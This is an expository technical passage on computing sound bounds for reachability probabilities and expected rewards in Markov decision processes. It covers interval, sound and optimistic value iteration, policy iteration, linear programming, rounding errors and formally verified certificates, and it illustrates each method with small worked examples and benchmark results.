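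That the gap closes depends on the reduction. In the reduced model, no policy can avoid "won" and "lost" forever. Suppose that the operator for maximal probabilities had two fixed points, u and v. Let σ be the policy that picks the best action in every state according to u, and let P be the matrix of its transition probabilities between the undecided states. At u, following σ for one step gives exactly the maximum, while at v it gives at most the maximum. Subtracting one from the other yields

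u − v ≤ P(u − v) ≤ P²(u − v) ≤ … ≤ Pⁿ(u − v).

The entries of Pⁿ are probabilities of still being undecided after n steps, and they tend to 0. So u ≤ v, and exchanging u and v gives v ≤ u. The fixed point is therefore unique, and both sequences must converge to it. The argument fails for the two rooms before they are collapsed, because the policy that keeps walking between them never leaves the undecided states, so the entries of Pⁿ do not tend to 0.

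The speed of convergence follows from the same idea. Let η be the smallest positive transition probability in the model. Sort the undecided states into layers, so that every action in the first layer has some chance of moving directly to "won" or "lost", every action in the second has some chance of moving to the first layer or beyond, and so on up to layer I. Whatever the policy does, it then reaches an end within I steps with probability at least η^I. After n blocks of I steps, the gap is at most

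(1 − η^I)ⁿ,

so interval iteration stops after at most I · ⌈log ε / log(1 − η^I)⌉ steps. The 0.998 chain has one layer and η = 0.001, which gives a limit of 6,905 steps for ε = 0.001. The true number is half that, because the formula counts only one of the two exits. For the coin-driven chain, with ten layers and η = 1/2, the limit is 70,710 steps. Haddad and Monmege's prototype needed 10,548 and returned [0.4995, 0.5005].

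These limits can grow exponentially with the number of layers. In the coin-driven chain the work does grow this way, roughly doubling with each extra step to the goal. The formula still has some practical use. A program can run the lower iteration alone for a while, add the guaranteed maximum gap to get a first upper bound, and only then start the second sequence. In favourable cases this nearly halves the computing time.

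The running time also depends on which states' gaps the stopping test checks. Most users care about one initial state, and its interval may be narrow long before the others are. Haddad and Monmege construct a chain of length n in which the initial state reaches the required precision after n − 1 steps, while another state takes on the order of n² steps. For n = 20, the initial state takes 19 steps and the other state takes 257.

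In principle, the interval can be used to find the exact optimal value. If all transition probabilities are fractions, the optimal value is also a fraction, and its denominator cannot exceed a bound that can be calculated from the model. Once the interval is narrow enough to contain only one such fraction, that fraction is the optimal value, and the current best actions form an optimal policy. The number of steps that guarantees this is much smaller than in earlier work but still enormous. For the three-state 0.998 chain, the formula gives about two trillion steps.

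### A starting point for expected rewards

Interval iteration for probabilities can use 1 as its first upper bound, because no probability exceeds 1. An expected total reward or cost has no such limit. If every step in the middle of the 0.998 chain costs 1, the expected cost until the system leaves is 500. Starting the upper iteration at 100 would give 1 + 0.998 · 100 = 100.8 after one update, and the sequence would rise towards 500 from below, so none of its values would be a valid upper bound.

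Baier, Klein and colleagues, in *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker* (2017), solve this by counting visits. They assume that every policy reaches a final state with probability 1, which also rules out end components elsewhere. Under a fixed memoryless policy, the expected total reward is the sum, over all states, of the expected number of visits to the state times the reward per visit. The expected number of visits to a state t is

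(probability of ever reaching t) / (1 − probability of returning to t).

The numerator is at most 1, so an upper bound below 1 on the probability of returning to a state, if it holds under every policy, limits the expected number of visits to that state. Multiplying each state's limit by the largest reward available there gives a safe starting point. In the 0.998 chain, the probability of returning to the middle is 0.998, so the limit is 1/0.002 = 500 visits, which happens to be exact.

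Larger models need a quick way to bound the probability of returning, and Baier and colleagues offer two. An example that illustrates both is a game in which a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads ten times in a row. The state is the length of the current run of heads, from 0 to 9. Tails sends the player back to 0, and each toss costs 1. The exact expected cost is 2,046.

The cruder method uses groups of states that can all reach one another. In a group of k states, some path of at most k − 1 moves leads from any state to one where the system can leave the group. If every move within the group has probability at least p, and every action that can leave does so with probability at least r, then the probability of never returning to a given state is at least p^(k−1) · r. In the coin game this is (1/2)⁹ · 1/2 = 1/1,024 for every state. The resulting bound is 1,024 expected visits to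 each of the ten states, which gives a total cost of 10,240, about five times the true figure.

The finer method works backwards from the end. With a run of nine, the player finishes on the next toss with probability 1/2, so the expected number of visits to that state is at most 2. With a run of eight, the player needs two more successful tosses, which have probability 1/4, so the expected number of visits is at most 4. Adding the bounds for every run from nine down to zero gives 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 visits in total. This bound is exact for this game but not in general. If a state has several actions, the method uses the least favourable one.

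Updating a valid upper bound can make it worse. Baier and colleagues give a small MDP in which the true values of two states are 12 and 6. Starting from upper bounds of 14 and 10, one update returns 16 and 7. Both are still valid, but the first is now farther from the true value. Their algorithm therefore keeps the smaller of the old and new upper bounds at each state, and the larger of the old and new lower bounds, so that neither bound ever gets worse.

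### What the second side costs

Baier and colleagues tested this in PRISM on 294 model-property combinations from its standard benchmark suite, with ε = 10⁻⁶. Under the absolute stopping rule, plain value iteration missed the requested precision in 67 cases. Only two errors exceeded 0.001 and none exceeded 0.01, which fits the impression that the customary rule usually does little harm. The two largest errors came from the same model, a randomised protocol for reaching agreement among several processes. For one of them, the exact answer is 3,267 steps, and the error was larger when the program measured changes relative to the estimates.

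| Quantity | Value iteration | Interval iteration |
|---|---|---|
| Expected steps, absolute rule | 3,266.9987 | 3,267.0000005 |
| Expected steps, relative rule | 3,262.69 | 3,267.0016 |
| Probability in an error-handler model | 0.3286 | 0.6871 |

Baier and colleagues came across the example in the last row in separate work on a simplified model of an error handler, not in the benchmark suite. It is the most worrying of the three because nobody had designed the model to cause trouble, and the reported probability was less than half the correct one.

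The guarantee required a moderate amount of extra computation. On the benchmarks with expected rewards, interval iteration needed at most about six times as many rounds as value iteration, apart from one case that went from 5 rounds to 159. Each round also does two updates instead of one. The largest relative increases in running time were in cases that took less than a second with value iteration. Processing the model in pieces, starting with the states nearest the end, often cut the number of multiplications by a factor of ten or more for both methods.

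The quality of the starting bound mattered less than one might expect. For minimal expected costs, an older planning technique constructs a policy and uses a bound on that policy's cost. This bound was often several orders of magnitude lower than the one from counting visits, but the number of rounds did not fall in proportion, because the gap shrinks by a roughly constant factor per round. In the 0.998 chain, making the starting bound a thousand times larger adds 3,450 steps, whatever its original size. A starting bound can still be too large to be practical, however. With the cruder of the two counting methods, it was too large for an ordinary floating-point number on about half of the benchmarks.

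A more recent comparison by Hartmanns and colleagues covers 80 benchmarks, chosen partly for their difficulty, with a dozen models included for their end components. They set the stopping threshold to one in a million and counted a result as wrong only if it was off by more than one in a thousand. Storm's plain value iteration solved 74 benchmarks correctly and got 5 wrong. Its interval iteration solved 77 within the 15-minute time limit and got none wrong. Plain value iteration was the fastest method overall, and newer sound methods beat interval iteration on some models. The guarantee also depends on a correct implementation. In a second model checker, mcsta, interval iteration returned 12 wrong results, compared with 7 for plain value iteration, and Hartmanns and colleagues suspect bugs in the code that collapses end components.

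## Cheaper upper bounds for fully observable models

On the 0.998 chain, interval iteration takes about 3,450 rounds to reduce the gap to 0.001, even though the answer, 0.5, is obvious from the chain. Newer methods reach a sound upper bound with less computation. Most still update every state, but one kind can leave most of the model unexplored.

### Extrapolating from the first k steps

Quatmann and Katoen obtain both bounds from information that value iteration can collect as it climbs. Call a state undecided if it is not a target but can still reach one. For each undecided state s, their algorithm, sound value iteration, keeps two numbers:

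- reachₖ(s), the probability of reaching a target within k steps, and
- stayₖ(s), the probability of still being undecided after k steps.

One round of averaging over successors turns the numbers for k into those for k + 1. Take a Markov chain first, where there are no actions to choose. A path from s that reaches a target either does so within k steps or is in some undecided state after k steps and reaches a target later. If u is an upper bound on the value of every undecided state, then

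V(s) ≤ reachₖ(s) + stayₖ(s) · u.

With u = 1, this is the upper bound of interval iteration. To find a better u, apply the inequality to the undecided state m that has the highest value, and use that value as u:

V(m) ≤ reachₖ(m) + stayₖ(m) · V(m), and therefore V(m) ≤ reachₖ(m) / (1 − stayₖ(m)).

The state m is unknown, but the largest of these ratios over all undecided states is a safe choice for u. By the same argument, the smallest ratio is a lower bound ℓ on the values of all undecided states.

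*Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* explains the ratio as the sum of a geometric series. In the best case, a path still undecided after k steps is back at m with another k steps to go. Repeating this forever gives reach · (1 + stay + stay² + …) = reach / (1 − stay).

In the 0.998 chain, one step gives reach = 0.001 and stay = 0.998 for the middle state, so the ratio is 0.001/(1 − 0.998) = 0.5. The middle state is the only undecided state, so u and ℓ are both 0.5 and the computation ends after one step. For a similar chain that stays put with probability 0.98, the stochastic-games paper reports that sound value iteration takes one step and interval iteration takes 682 at a precision of one in a million.

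A single undecided state is the most favourable case. Suppose there are two, A and B. From A, the system moves to the goal with probability 0.3, to failure with probability 0.1 and to B with probability 0.6. From B, it moves to A or to failure with probability 0.5 each. After two steps the numbers are:

| State | reach₂ | stay₂ | Ratio | Interval | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.429 | [0.364, 0.429] | 0.429 |
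| B | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.214 | [0.214, 0.279] | 0.214 |

At this point, sound value iteration has a gap of 0.064, compared with 0.3 for interval iteration. Its gap at s is stayₖ(s) · (u − ℓ), which becomes small when either factor does, whereas the gap in interval iteration shrinks only as stayₖ(s) does. If both methods start from the same bounds, sound value iteration never needs more rounds than interval iteration.

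It also removes the need for a starting bound on expected rewards. The algorithm replaces reachₖ(s) with the expected reward collected within k steps. If each step in the middle of the 0.998 chain costs 1, the ratio after one step is 1/0.002 = 500, the exact expected cost. The game that ends after ten heads in a row takes longer, because the ratio is undefined until every state has some chance of finishing. After 10 rounds, the upper bound is 10 · 1,024 = 10,240, the same as the cruder visit-counting method gives. After 20 rounds, it is about 3,408, compared with a true expected cost of 2,046.

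Quatmann and Katoen compared the two methods in Storm on 130 combinations of a model and a property. Sound value iteration needed fewer rounds on almost all of them and was about 20% faster on average. It did best on models that require many rounds.

### What choices between actions complicate

In an MDP, reachₖ and stayₖ depend on the policy. The algorithm picks the actions that maximise reach + stay · u under the current u. An example from the same paper shows that then lowering u to the largest ratio, as before, can produce a false bound.

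From the start state, a player can make a direct attempt, which succeeds with probability 0.3, fails with probability 0.3 and otherwise returns to the start. Repeating it until it succeeds or fails gives a success probability of 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. The player can instead take a detour, which fails immediately with probability 0.2 and otherwise leads through up to two more states. Each has a 0.1 chance of success, and the detour fails if neither succeeds. The detour succeeds with probability only 0.8 · 0.19 = 0.152, but it takes longer to fail. After two steps it has reach = 0.08 and stay = 0.72, so with u = 1 it scores 0.80. A direct attempt followed by the detour scores 0.62. The algorithm therefore picks the detour, whose ratio is 0.08/0.28 = 0.29. The other two states have lower ratios, so u would drop to 0.29, which is below the optimal value of 0.5.

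The detour looked best only because u was high. In the first step, the detour scores 0.8u and the direct attempt scores 0.3 + 0.4u, so the detour is optimal only if u is at least 0.75. Sound value iteration records the lowest u at which all its choices so far remain optimal, called the decision value, and never lowers u below it. In the example, u drops to 0.75 and stays there. With u = 0.75, the direct attempt scores higher from the third step on. Each further step multiplies stay at the start by 0.4, so the gap closes even though u no longer improves.

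The 2025 extension, *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games*, covers games in which each state belongs to one of two players, one trying to reach the target and the other trying to prevent it. Each player needs a decision value, because the maximiser chooses according to u and the minimiser according to ℓ. The paper also gives a two-page proof, missing from the 2018 article, that the chosen policies are optimal for the k-step score. End components are harder to handle. A program can merge them beforehand in an MDP, but not in a game, where the states of one end component may have different values. The algorithm instead finds the best exits of an end component, removes those states, and repeats the search in whatever end components remain. Simply forcing the maximiser to leave through the exit that currently looks best can fail. In one example with two states, that exit alternates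 between them, and the bounds stay at 0 and 1 forever. A maximiser's state also keeps its old numbers for a round if the update would raise its upper bound.

### Guessing an upper bound and checking it

Plain value iteration usually ends close to the true value but doesn't guarantee it. *Optimistic Value Iteration*, by Hartmanns and Kaminski, uses this closeness to find upper bounds. It runs plain value iteration until the estimates hardly change, adds a small amount to each, and then applies one Bellman update to every state. If the update raises none of the new estimates, they are all upper bounds.

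The proof takes a few lines. Let u be an estimate with u = 1 at the targets, u ≥ 0 elsewhere and Bu ≤ u in every state. Value iteration from below starts with x₀, which is 1 at the targets and 0 elsewhere, so x₀ ≤ u. The Bellman operator is monotone, meaning that higher inputs never produce lower outputs. Hence if xₖ ≤ u, then

xₖ₊₁ = Bxₖ ≤ Bu ≤ u.

By induction, every xₖ is at most u. The sequence converges to the optimal value V, so V ≤ u as well.

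On the 0.998 chain, an update turns an estimate x for the middle state into 0.998x + 0.001. A guess of 0.5005 becomes 0.500499, which is lower, so 0.5005 is an upper bound. A guess of 0.4998 becomes 0.4998004, which is higher, so it fails the check. Because this chain has a unique fixed point, the failed guess is a valid lower bound, and value iteration can continue from it.

Sometimes an update raises some of the guess's estimates and lowers others. The guess may still be correct, because an update can make a valid upper bound worse, as in the small MDP of Baier and colleagues. Like their algorithm, optimistic value iteration therefore keeps the smaller of the old and new estimates in each state, and it continues updating the guess and the lower bound together. It accepts the guess if an update raises no estimate. It abandons the guess if an update lowers no estimate, if the lower bound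 exceeds the guess in any state, or if the check takes too many rounds. After abandoning a guess, it cuts the stopping threshold at least in half, resumes value iteration from below and later guesses again.

Suppose a user wants a gap of 0.001 on the 0.998 chain, and the program adds 0.001 to each estimate and starts with a stopping threshold of 0.001. Its first guess, after two steps, is about 0.003, and the program rejects it after one update. If the program halves the threshold after every failure and discards the rejected guesses, it succeeds on the tenth attempt, after about 3,100 steps. This is only slightly fewer than the 3,450 rounds of interval iteration, but nearly all of the program's steps update one number instead of two.

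The proof does not require a unique fixed point, so the check can succeed in models where the bounds of interval iteration never meet. In the game with two rooms and a value of 0.4, a guess of 0.41 for both rooms passes because the update leaves it unchanged. This gives the interval [0.4, 0.41] instead of [0.4, 1], without any merging.

Optimistic value iteration always terminates if end components have been merged. Without merging, it may never terminate when computing a maximal probability. *Optimistic Value Iteration* reports no such case on its benchmarks, but Hartmanns and colleagues later tested more models with end components and found several on which the method terminated only after merging.

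In the original tests, which covered 94 combinations of a model and a property, optimistic value iteration usually took less than 50% longer than plain value iteration, which gives no guarantee. In many of the cases where it took much longer, plain value iteration had returned a wrong result. For expected rewards, optimistic value iteration was faster than interval iteration and, with a few exceptions, faster than sound value iteration. For probabilities, no method was clearly fastest when the time for preparing the model was included.

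### Guessing the value of single states

*Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, JafariRaviz and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that guesses the value of one state at a time. Given a guess g for state s, the algorithm treats s as a final state worth g, solves the rest of the model and then updates s once. The true value of s is higher than g if the updated value is higher, and lower than g if the updated value is lower.

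In the chain with A and B, suppose the guess for A is 0.5. Then the value of B is 0.25, and updating A gives 0.3 + 0.6 · 0.25 = 0.45. This is less than 0.5, so the value of A is below 0.5. A guess of 0.25 gives 0.375, which is more than 0.25, so the value of A is above 0.25. Each guess halves the interval that contains the value of A, and ten guesses bring its width below 0.001.

Value iteration is slow when many steps separate a state from the nearest state whose value is known, because information has to travel back through every step in between. Guessing the values of some states shortens this distance. If the n states of a Markov chain are sorted by distance into k layers, the middle third contains about k/3 layers, and at least one of them has at most 3n/k states, since otherwise these layers would contain more than n states in total. Guessing the value of every state in that layer gives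 the states behind it a nearer state whose value is treated as known, and at most two thirds of the layers remain. Repeating this leaves at most √n layers and requires guessing the values of at most 9√n states.

The guesses are nested, since the algorithm has to solve the rest of the model again for each guess, including all the other guessed states. For probabilities, the total number of updates is at most

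(n · log(1/ε) / δ)^(c√n),

where δ is the smallest positive transition probability, ε is the precision and c is a constant. Earlier variants of value iteration can need a number of updates that is exponential in n. For a chain with 10,000 states, the exponent is now a multiple of 100 instead of 10,000. That is still far too many updates to carry out, so the result matters mainly as theory. It also holds only for Markov chains. In an MDP, the relevant layers depend on the optimal policy, which nobody knows in advance, and it is an open question whether a fast preparation step can achieve the same.

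The practical version guesses fewer states and prefers those that have wide intervals and many connections. Chatterjee and colleagues tested it in Storm against interval, sound and optimistic value iteration. On 474 problems that all four methods solved, the results were:

| Outcome | Problems |
|---|---|
| Every method took at most 0.1 seconds | 170 |
| Slowest and fastest within 10% of each other | 135 |
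| An older method was fastest | 83 |
| Guessing was fastest | 86 |

In the last group, guessing was on average 1.28 times as fast as sound value iteration, 1.33 times as fast as interval iteration and 2.71 times as fast as optimistic value iteration. These averages cover only the problems where guessing was fastest. For about two thirds of all the problems, the choice of method hardly mattered.

### Leaving most states unvisited

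All the methods so far store numbers for every state, but a large model may not fit into memory. *Verification of Markov Decision Processes Using Learning Algorithms* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2014) uses the two bounds to decide which states to build. Every state the program has not yet reached has the interval [0, 1]. The program then repeats three steps.

1. Simulate a path from the initial state, always taking the action with the highest upper bound. Pick successors at random, for instance with a preference for those whose intervals are wide.
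2. When the path ends, go back along it and update both bounds of each visited state.
3. Stop if the gap at the initial state is at most ε.

Suppose the initial state offers two actions. The first reaches the goal with probability 0.9, fails with probability 0.0995 and enters a fault-handling routine with a million states with probability 0.0005. The second fails with probability 0.5 and otherwise enters another region with a million states. Without visiting any of these two million states, the program can bound the first action's value between 0.9 and 0.9005, and the second's between 0 and 0.5. The optimal value is therefore in [0.9, 0.9005], so with ε = 0.001 the program can stop there.

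It can ignore the fault handler because the system rarely gets there, and the other region because no optimal policy goes there. Both conclusions require the upper bound. A lower bound alone would show that 0.9 is achievable, but could not rule out that the second action is better.

End components again cause trouble because a simulated path may stay in one forever while its upper bounds remain at 1. The program therefore looks for end components in the part of the model it has built and merges them as it finds them. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, an extended version from 2024, corrects errors in the original and fills in details.

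How much this saves depends on the model. If the system spreads its probability evenly over all states, the program must visit nearly all of them anyway, so the simulations only add work. Hartmanns and colleagues note that in earlier comparisons partial exploration made some models faster to solve and others slower. They left partial exploration out of their tests because it can be combined with any of the methods they compare and would benefit equally from a faster one.

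### Policy iteration and linear programming

Two older techniques avoid the problem of deciding when to stop. Policy iteration starts with any memoryless policy, computes its value in every state, and switches each state to the action that looks best under those values. It repeats these steps until the policy stops changing. There are finitely many memoryless policies and each round improves the current one, so the process ends with an optimal policy and its exact value.

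Linear programming treats the values as unknowns. For maximal reachability, it minimises the sum of all x(s), subject to x(s) = 1 at the targets, 0 ≤ x(s) ≤ 1 elsewhere and

x(s) ≥ Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′) for every other state s and every action a.

These constraints mean that a Bellman update cannot raise x, which is the condition optimistic value iteration checks for its guesses. Every x that satisfies them is therefore an upper bound, and the linear program finds the lowest one. It can be solved in polynomial time, while value iteration and policy iteration can both take exponential time in the worst case.

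Both techniques are exact in theory, but programs usually run them with rounded numbers. Hartmanns and colleagues give an example in which policy iteration can go wrong. From the start state, one action succeeds with probability 0.1. The other leads to a state from which the process succeeds with probability δ/2, fails with probability δ/2 and otherwise returns to the start. Always taking the second action succeeds with probability 0.5. A program that begins with the first action computes an advantage of only 0.4δ for switching, because the calculation assumes that the first action is used after a return to the start. If δ is one in a million, and the program computes each policy's success probability to within one in a million, the error can hide this advantage and make the program stop at 0.1.

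For linear programming, they extend Haddad and Monmege's coin-driven chain, with n steps to each end instead of ten. In every state between the start and the two ends, the player may also jump to an end, winning or losing with probability 1/2 each. The best policy jumps only in the state just before the losing end, and it wins with probability 2/3. For large n, all the solvers that use rounded numbers return about 1/2 instead.

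The reason lies in the tolerance of the solver, which is the amount by which it allows a solution to violate a constraint. If the start has the value 1/2, the largest violation can be as small as 2^−(n+1). A solver can therefore accept the wrong answer as soon as this number is below its tolerance. For Gurobi and HiGHS, two widely used solvers, this predicts the measured limits exactly:

| Tolerance | Largest n solved correctly | Violation at that n | Violation at n + 1 |
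|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 12 | 1.2 · 10⁻⁴ | 6.1 · 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 18 | 1.9 · 10⁻⁶ | 9.5 · 10⁻⁷ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 22 | 1.2 · 10⁻⁷ | 6.0 · 10⁻⁸ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 28 | 1.9 · 10⁻⁹ | 9.3 · 10⁻¹⁰ |

A stricter tolerance moves the limit but cannot remove it, much like the stopping threshold of plain value iteration.

### Which method to use

Hartmanns and colleagues compared the three families in Storm and mcsta, using ten solvers for the linear programs. They chose the 80 benchmarks in their main test set from a collection of more than 400, and Storm's plain value iteration solved 74 of the 80 correctly. A separate set of 200 comes from runtime monitoring. Its models often return to their initial state, which makes them numerically difficult.

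Linear programming did poorly on the main set despite its theoretical advantage. With default settings and no optimisations, the results for a selection of solvers were:

| Solver | Correct | Wrong | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi (in Storm) | 47 | 1 | 32 |
| COPT | 44 | 1 | 35 |
| HiGHS | 38 | 1 | 41 |
| Mosek | 32 | 0 | 48 |
| GLPK | 7 | 0 | 73 |
| SoPlex, exact fractions | 10 | 0 | 70 |
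| Z3, exact fractions | 1 | 0 | 79 |

The tolerance mattered here too. In a separate run, Gurobi returned 9 wrong results at a tolerance of 10⁻³, 1 at its default of 10⁻⁶ and none at 10⁻⁹. The strictest setting took only about 8% longer in total than the loosest, so there is little reason to use a loose tolerance.

The reliability of policy iteration depended on how it computed the value of each policy. It returned between 3 and 10 wrong results with several common approximate equation solvers, and none with optimistic value iteration. Running value iteration briefly beforehand helped both policy iteration and linear programming by giving them a good initial policy or good initial bounds. Processing the model in pieces also helped.

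No sound variant of value iteration was clearly the best. In Storm, interval iteration, sound value iteration and optimistic value iteration all returned no wrong results. In mcsta, optimistic value iteration returned 2 wrong results and sound value iteration 13, which Hartmanns and colleagues attribute at least partly to the suspected bugs in merging end components. Switching between the two programs changed the running time about as much as switching between methods. On more than ten benchmarks, it was also not uncommon for two algorithms to differ by 30% on one machine and hardly at all on another. The average gains of 20% to 30% reported for some of the newer methods are therefore too small to determine which method to use for a particular model.

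Hartmanns and colleagues recommend plain or optimistic value iteration as the default. Plain value iteration was wrong on 5 of the 80 benchmarks, so the optimistic variant is the better choice when the result has to be right. Policy iteration also did well on the main set when value iteration supplied its first policy. On the monitoring models, plain value iteration was often wrong, and policy iteration and linear programming clearly outperformed all the methods based on value iteration. Choosing the best method for each model would be much faster than using any one method throughout, but nobody yet has a reliable rule for making that choice from the model's structure.

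Policy iteration was the strongest option for computing results as exact fractions. It solved 27 of the 80 benchmarks, compared with 25 for an exact variant of value iteration. When Storm processed the models in pieces, policy iteration solved up to 50.

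## Rounding errors, certificates and estimated probabilities

The proofs behind interval iteration and its faster variants assume exact arithmetic and exact transition probabilities. Real programs round nearly every number they compute, and engineers often have only estimates of the probabilities. Rounding errors or estimation errors can make a bound false even though the proofs are correct.

### How rounding makes a bound false

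Model checkers usually store numbers in double precision, a floating-point format that keeps about 16 significant digits. By default, the processor rounds each result to the nearest representable number, which may be higher or lower than the exact result. With only three digits, a lower bound of 2/3 would become 0.667, which is slightly too high if the true value is 2/3.

A slow chain can magnify a usually harmless error in the last digit. Suppose the middle state of a chain stays put with probability 0.9986 and moves to the goal or to failure with probability 0.0007 each, so the probability of reaching the goal is 0.5. A program that keeps three significant digits of each transition probability, and is otherwise exact, stores 0.9986 as 0.999. Its lower estimates then rise and its upper estimates fall towards the solution of x = 0.999x + 0.0007, which is 0.7, so the program eventually reports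 a tiny gap around a wrong answer. In double precision, rounding the probability of staying can shift the result by one part in a million if the probability of leaving is about 5 · 10⁻¹¹.

Directed rounding prevents this. Processors can round down or up, so the program rounds down when it computes a lower bound and up when it computes an upper bound. In the example, the lower iteration uses 0.998 as the probability of staying and converges to 0.0007/0.002 = 0.35, while the upper iteration uses 0.999 and converges to 0.7. The interval [0.35, 0.7] is correct, but more iterations will not narrow it. Directed rounding keeps the bounds sound but can slow or stop their convergence.

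Exact rational arithmetic avoids rounding by storing every number as a fraction, but the fractions can become very long. On the 0.998 chain, the lower bound after n steps has denominator 2 · 500ⁿ. By the time the gap falls below 0.001, after 3,451 steps, this denominator has more than 9,300 digits, although the true value is 1/2. Policy iteration suits exact arithmetic better because it solves one system of equations per policy instead of making thousands of small updates.

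### An implementation with a machine-checked proof

Even when an algorithm has been proved correct, its pseudocode or implementation can contain errors other than rounding. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) reports two examples. The published pseudocode for sound value iteration has an omission that matters on only one of the 78 models in the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set, a public collection of models with reference results. A version of interval iteration for expected rewards in the model checker mcsta diverges on some inputs.

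Kohlen and colleagues therefore implemented interval iteration for reachability probabilities and verified it in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. They first proved that, with real numbers, both bounds are always valid and the gap between them shrinks to zero. They then replaced the real numbers with floating-point numbers, using directed rounding, and proved that the resulting low-level code still returns valid bounds.

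The second part only has to show that each operation turns lower bounds into lower bounds and upper bounds into upper bounds, so it needs no estimate of how large the rounding errors are. Multiplication can break this property when numbers are negative. For example, −2 is a lower bound on 1, but (−2) · (−2) = 4 is not a lower bound on 1 · 1. Probabilities are never negative, so the proof can exclude this case.

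The theorem about the code does not guarantee that the gap closes, since a program that always returned 0 and 1 would also satisfy it. Kohlen and colleagues ran the code on 49 benchmark instances with between a million and 100 million states, and it reached a gap of 10⁻⁶ on all of them. It was about as fast as two unverified implementations in mcsta, one with ordinary rounding and one with directed rounding, and used about 20% more memory than the one with ordinary rounding. The results under ordinary and directed rounding differed by much less than 10⁻⁶, so ordinary rounding would have done no harm on these models.

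The proof covers only the iteration itself. The code that reads the model, converts its probabilities to floating-point numbers and collapses end components remains unverified. Leaving the end-component code unverified is a weakness, given the suspected bugs in that part of mcsta.

### Checking the result instead of the program

An alternative is to compute the result with any program, even an unreliable one, and check it with a small trusted program. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2023), in *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes*, used a form of this for discounted rewards. Their verified solvers are slow because they use exact arithmetic, so the paper also uses a fast floating-point program for all the iterations except the last. The verified solver then does one exact update. With discounting, the size of the change in this update is enough to bound the error, even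 if the earlier iterations were inaccurate.

Without discounting, a small change under a Bellman update does not bound the error, so the checker needs different evidence. Chatterjee and colleagues provide certificates, which are extra data that make a bound easy to check. Upper bounds on reachability probabilities need no data beyond the bounds themselves, because they are all valid if one exact Bellman update raises none of them. Optimistic value iteration uses the same test.

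The reverse of this check, that an update lowers none of the claimed values, is not enough to verify a lower bound. An update leaves any value at a dead end unchanged, so a false claim of 1 there would pass.

A certificate for a lower bound therefore also has to show that the system can make progress towards the target. It gives every state a rank, which is a whole number or infinity. Target states may have rank 0. Any other state with a finite rank must have a possible successor with a lower rank, and any state with a claimed lower bound above 0 must have a finite rank. The dead end's only successor is itself, so its rank must be infinite and its claimed lower bound must be 0.

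When a state has several actions, the same action must justify both the value and the rank. In the game with two rooms, the optimal value is 0.4, but suppose someone claims a lower bound of 0.9 for both rooms. The claim passes the value check because walking between the rooms preserves 0.9. If any action could justify a rank, room B would have rank 1, because the exit can lead to the goal, and room A would have rank 2, so the false claim would be accepted. For maximal probabilities, Chatterjee and colleagues therefore allow only actions that support the claimed value, meaning that the claimed values of the action's successors average at least the claimed value of the state. The average for the exit is only 0.4, so it does not support 0.9. Walking does, but it cannot lower the rank in both rooms, so the certificate fails. With a claim of 0.4, the exit supports the value and the certificate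 is valid.

To see why a valid certificate proves the bound, consider a policy that always picks a supporting action with a possible successor of lower rank, when there is one. Let x(s) be the claimed value of state s and W(s) the probability that this policy reaches the target from s. Suppose x is greater than W somewhere, and let s be a state where the excess x − W is largest. Then x(s) is at most the average of x over the successors of s, and W(s) equals the average of W over them, so every successor must have the same excess. One of them has a lower rank, so repeating the argument leads to a target state, which is a contradiction because W = 1 there and x cannot be greater. Therefore x ≤ W everywhere, and since the optimal value is at least W, it is also at least x.

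For minimal probabilities, a lower bound must hold under every policy, so every action in a state with a finite rank needs a successor of lower rank. For expected costs, upper bounds need ranks if missing the target counts as an infinite cost. Without ranks, a zero-cost loop that never reaches the target would pass the one-update check with a claimed upper bound of 0, although its true cost is infinite.

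### Certifying a benchmark collection

Chatterjee and colleagues proved in Isabelle/HOL that these conditions imply the bounds, and they generated a checker from the proof. They also extended Storm to produce certificates for both bounds, with a relative gap of at most 10⁻⁶ in every state. The checker uses exact fractions, which is practical because it makes only one update.

Producing a valid certificate with floating-point arithmetic is harder than producing a good estimate. Near the end of interval iteration, the changes become so small that rounding can reverse their direction, and the exact update then rejects the result. This does not mean that the bound is false, only that the certificate fails to prove it. Standard interval iteration produced many such invalid certificates. Directed rounding helped, and so did replacing the usual update with

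γx + (1 − γ)Bx,

where B is the Bellman operator and γ is now the weight of the old estimate, not a discount factor. This slows convergence but makes rounding less likely to break the check. The best floating-point variant combined directed rounding with γ = 0.05. Exact policy iteration needs no such measures, since its exact values pass the one-update checks in both directions.

The tests covered 366 instances from the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set, plus other models chosen for their end components. Within 15 minutes and 16 GB of memory, at least one of exact policy iteration and the best floating-point variant certified 396 of 447 instances. Each solved many instances that the other could not.

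| Task | Typical effect on running time |
|---|---|
| Producing certificates with exact policy iteration | At most doubles it, often much less |
| Producing certificates with the best floating-point variant | 1.5 to 4 times as long |
| Also running the verified checker, after exact policy iteration | Roughly doubles it again |

Storm usually produced a certificate within a minute for models with up to 100,000 states, but usually timed out on models with more than 10 million. The verified checker usually finished within 30 seconds on models with up to about a million states, and it spent much of its time reading the files.

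Chatterjee and colleagues report that failed certificates exposed bugs in Storm while they were writing the new code, but they report no wrong reference results. A certificate does not show that Storm built the right MDP from the user's description, because that step is unverified. But users do not need to trust the code that collapses end components, because the certificate's conditions are valid for any finite MDP.

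### Probabilities known only from samples

Exact arithmetic does not help if the transition probabilities themselves are uncertain. Suppose an engineer tries an action 1,000 times and it succeeds 400 times. The true probability is probably near 0.4, but no finite number of trials can prove that it lies in any interval smaller than [0, 1]. The engineer can only give an interval with a stated confidence. A common formula, Hoeffding's inequality, adds and subtracts

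√(ln(2/δ) / 2t),

where t is the number of trials and δ is the error probability that the engineer is willing to accept. For 90% confidence, δ = 0.1 and the interval is [0.361, 0.439].

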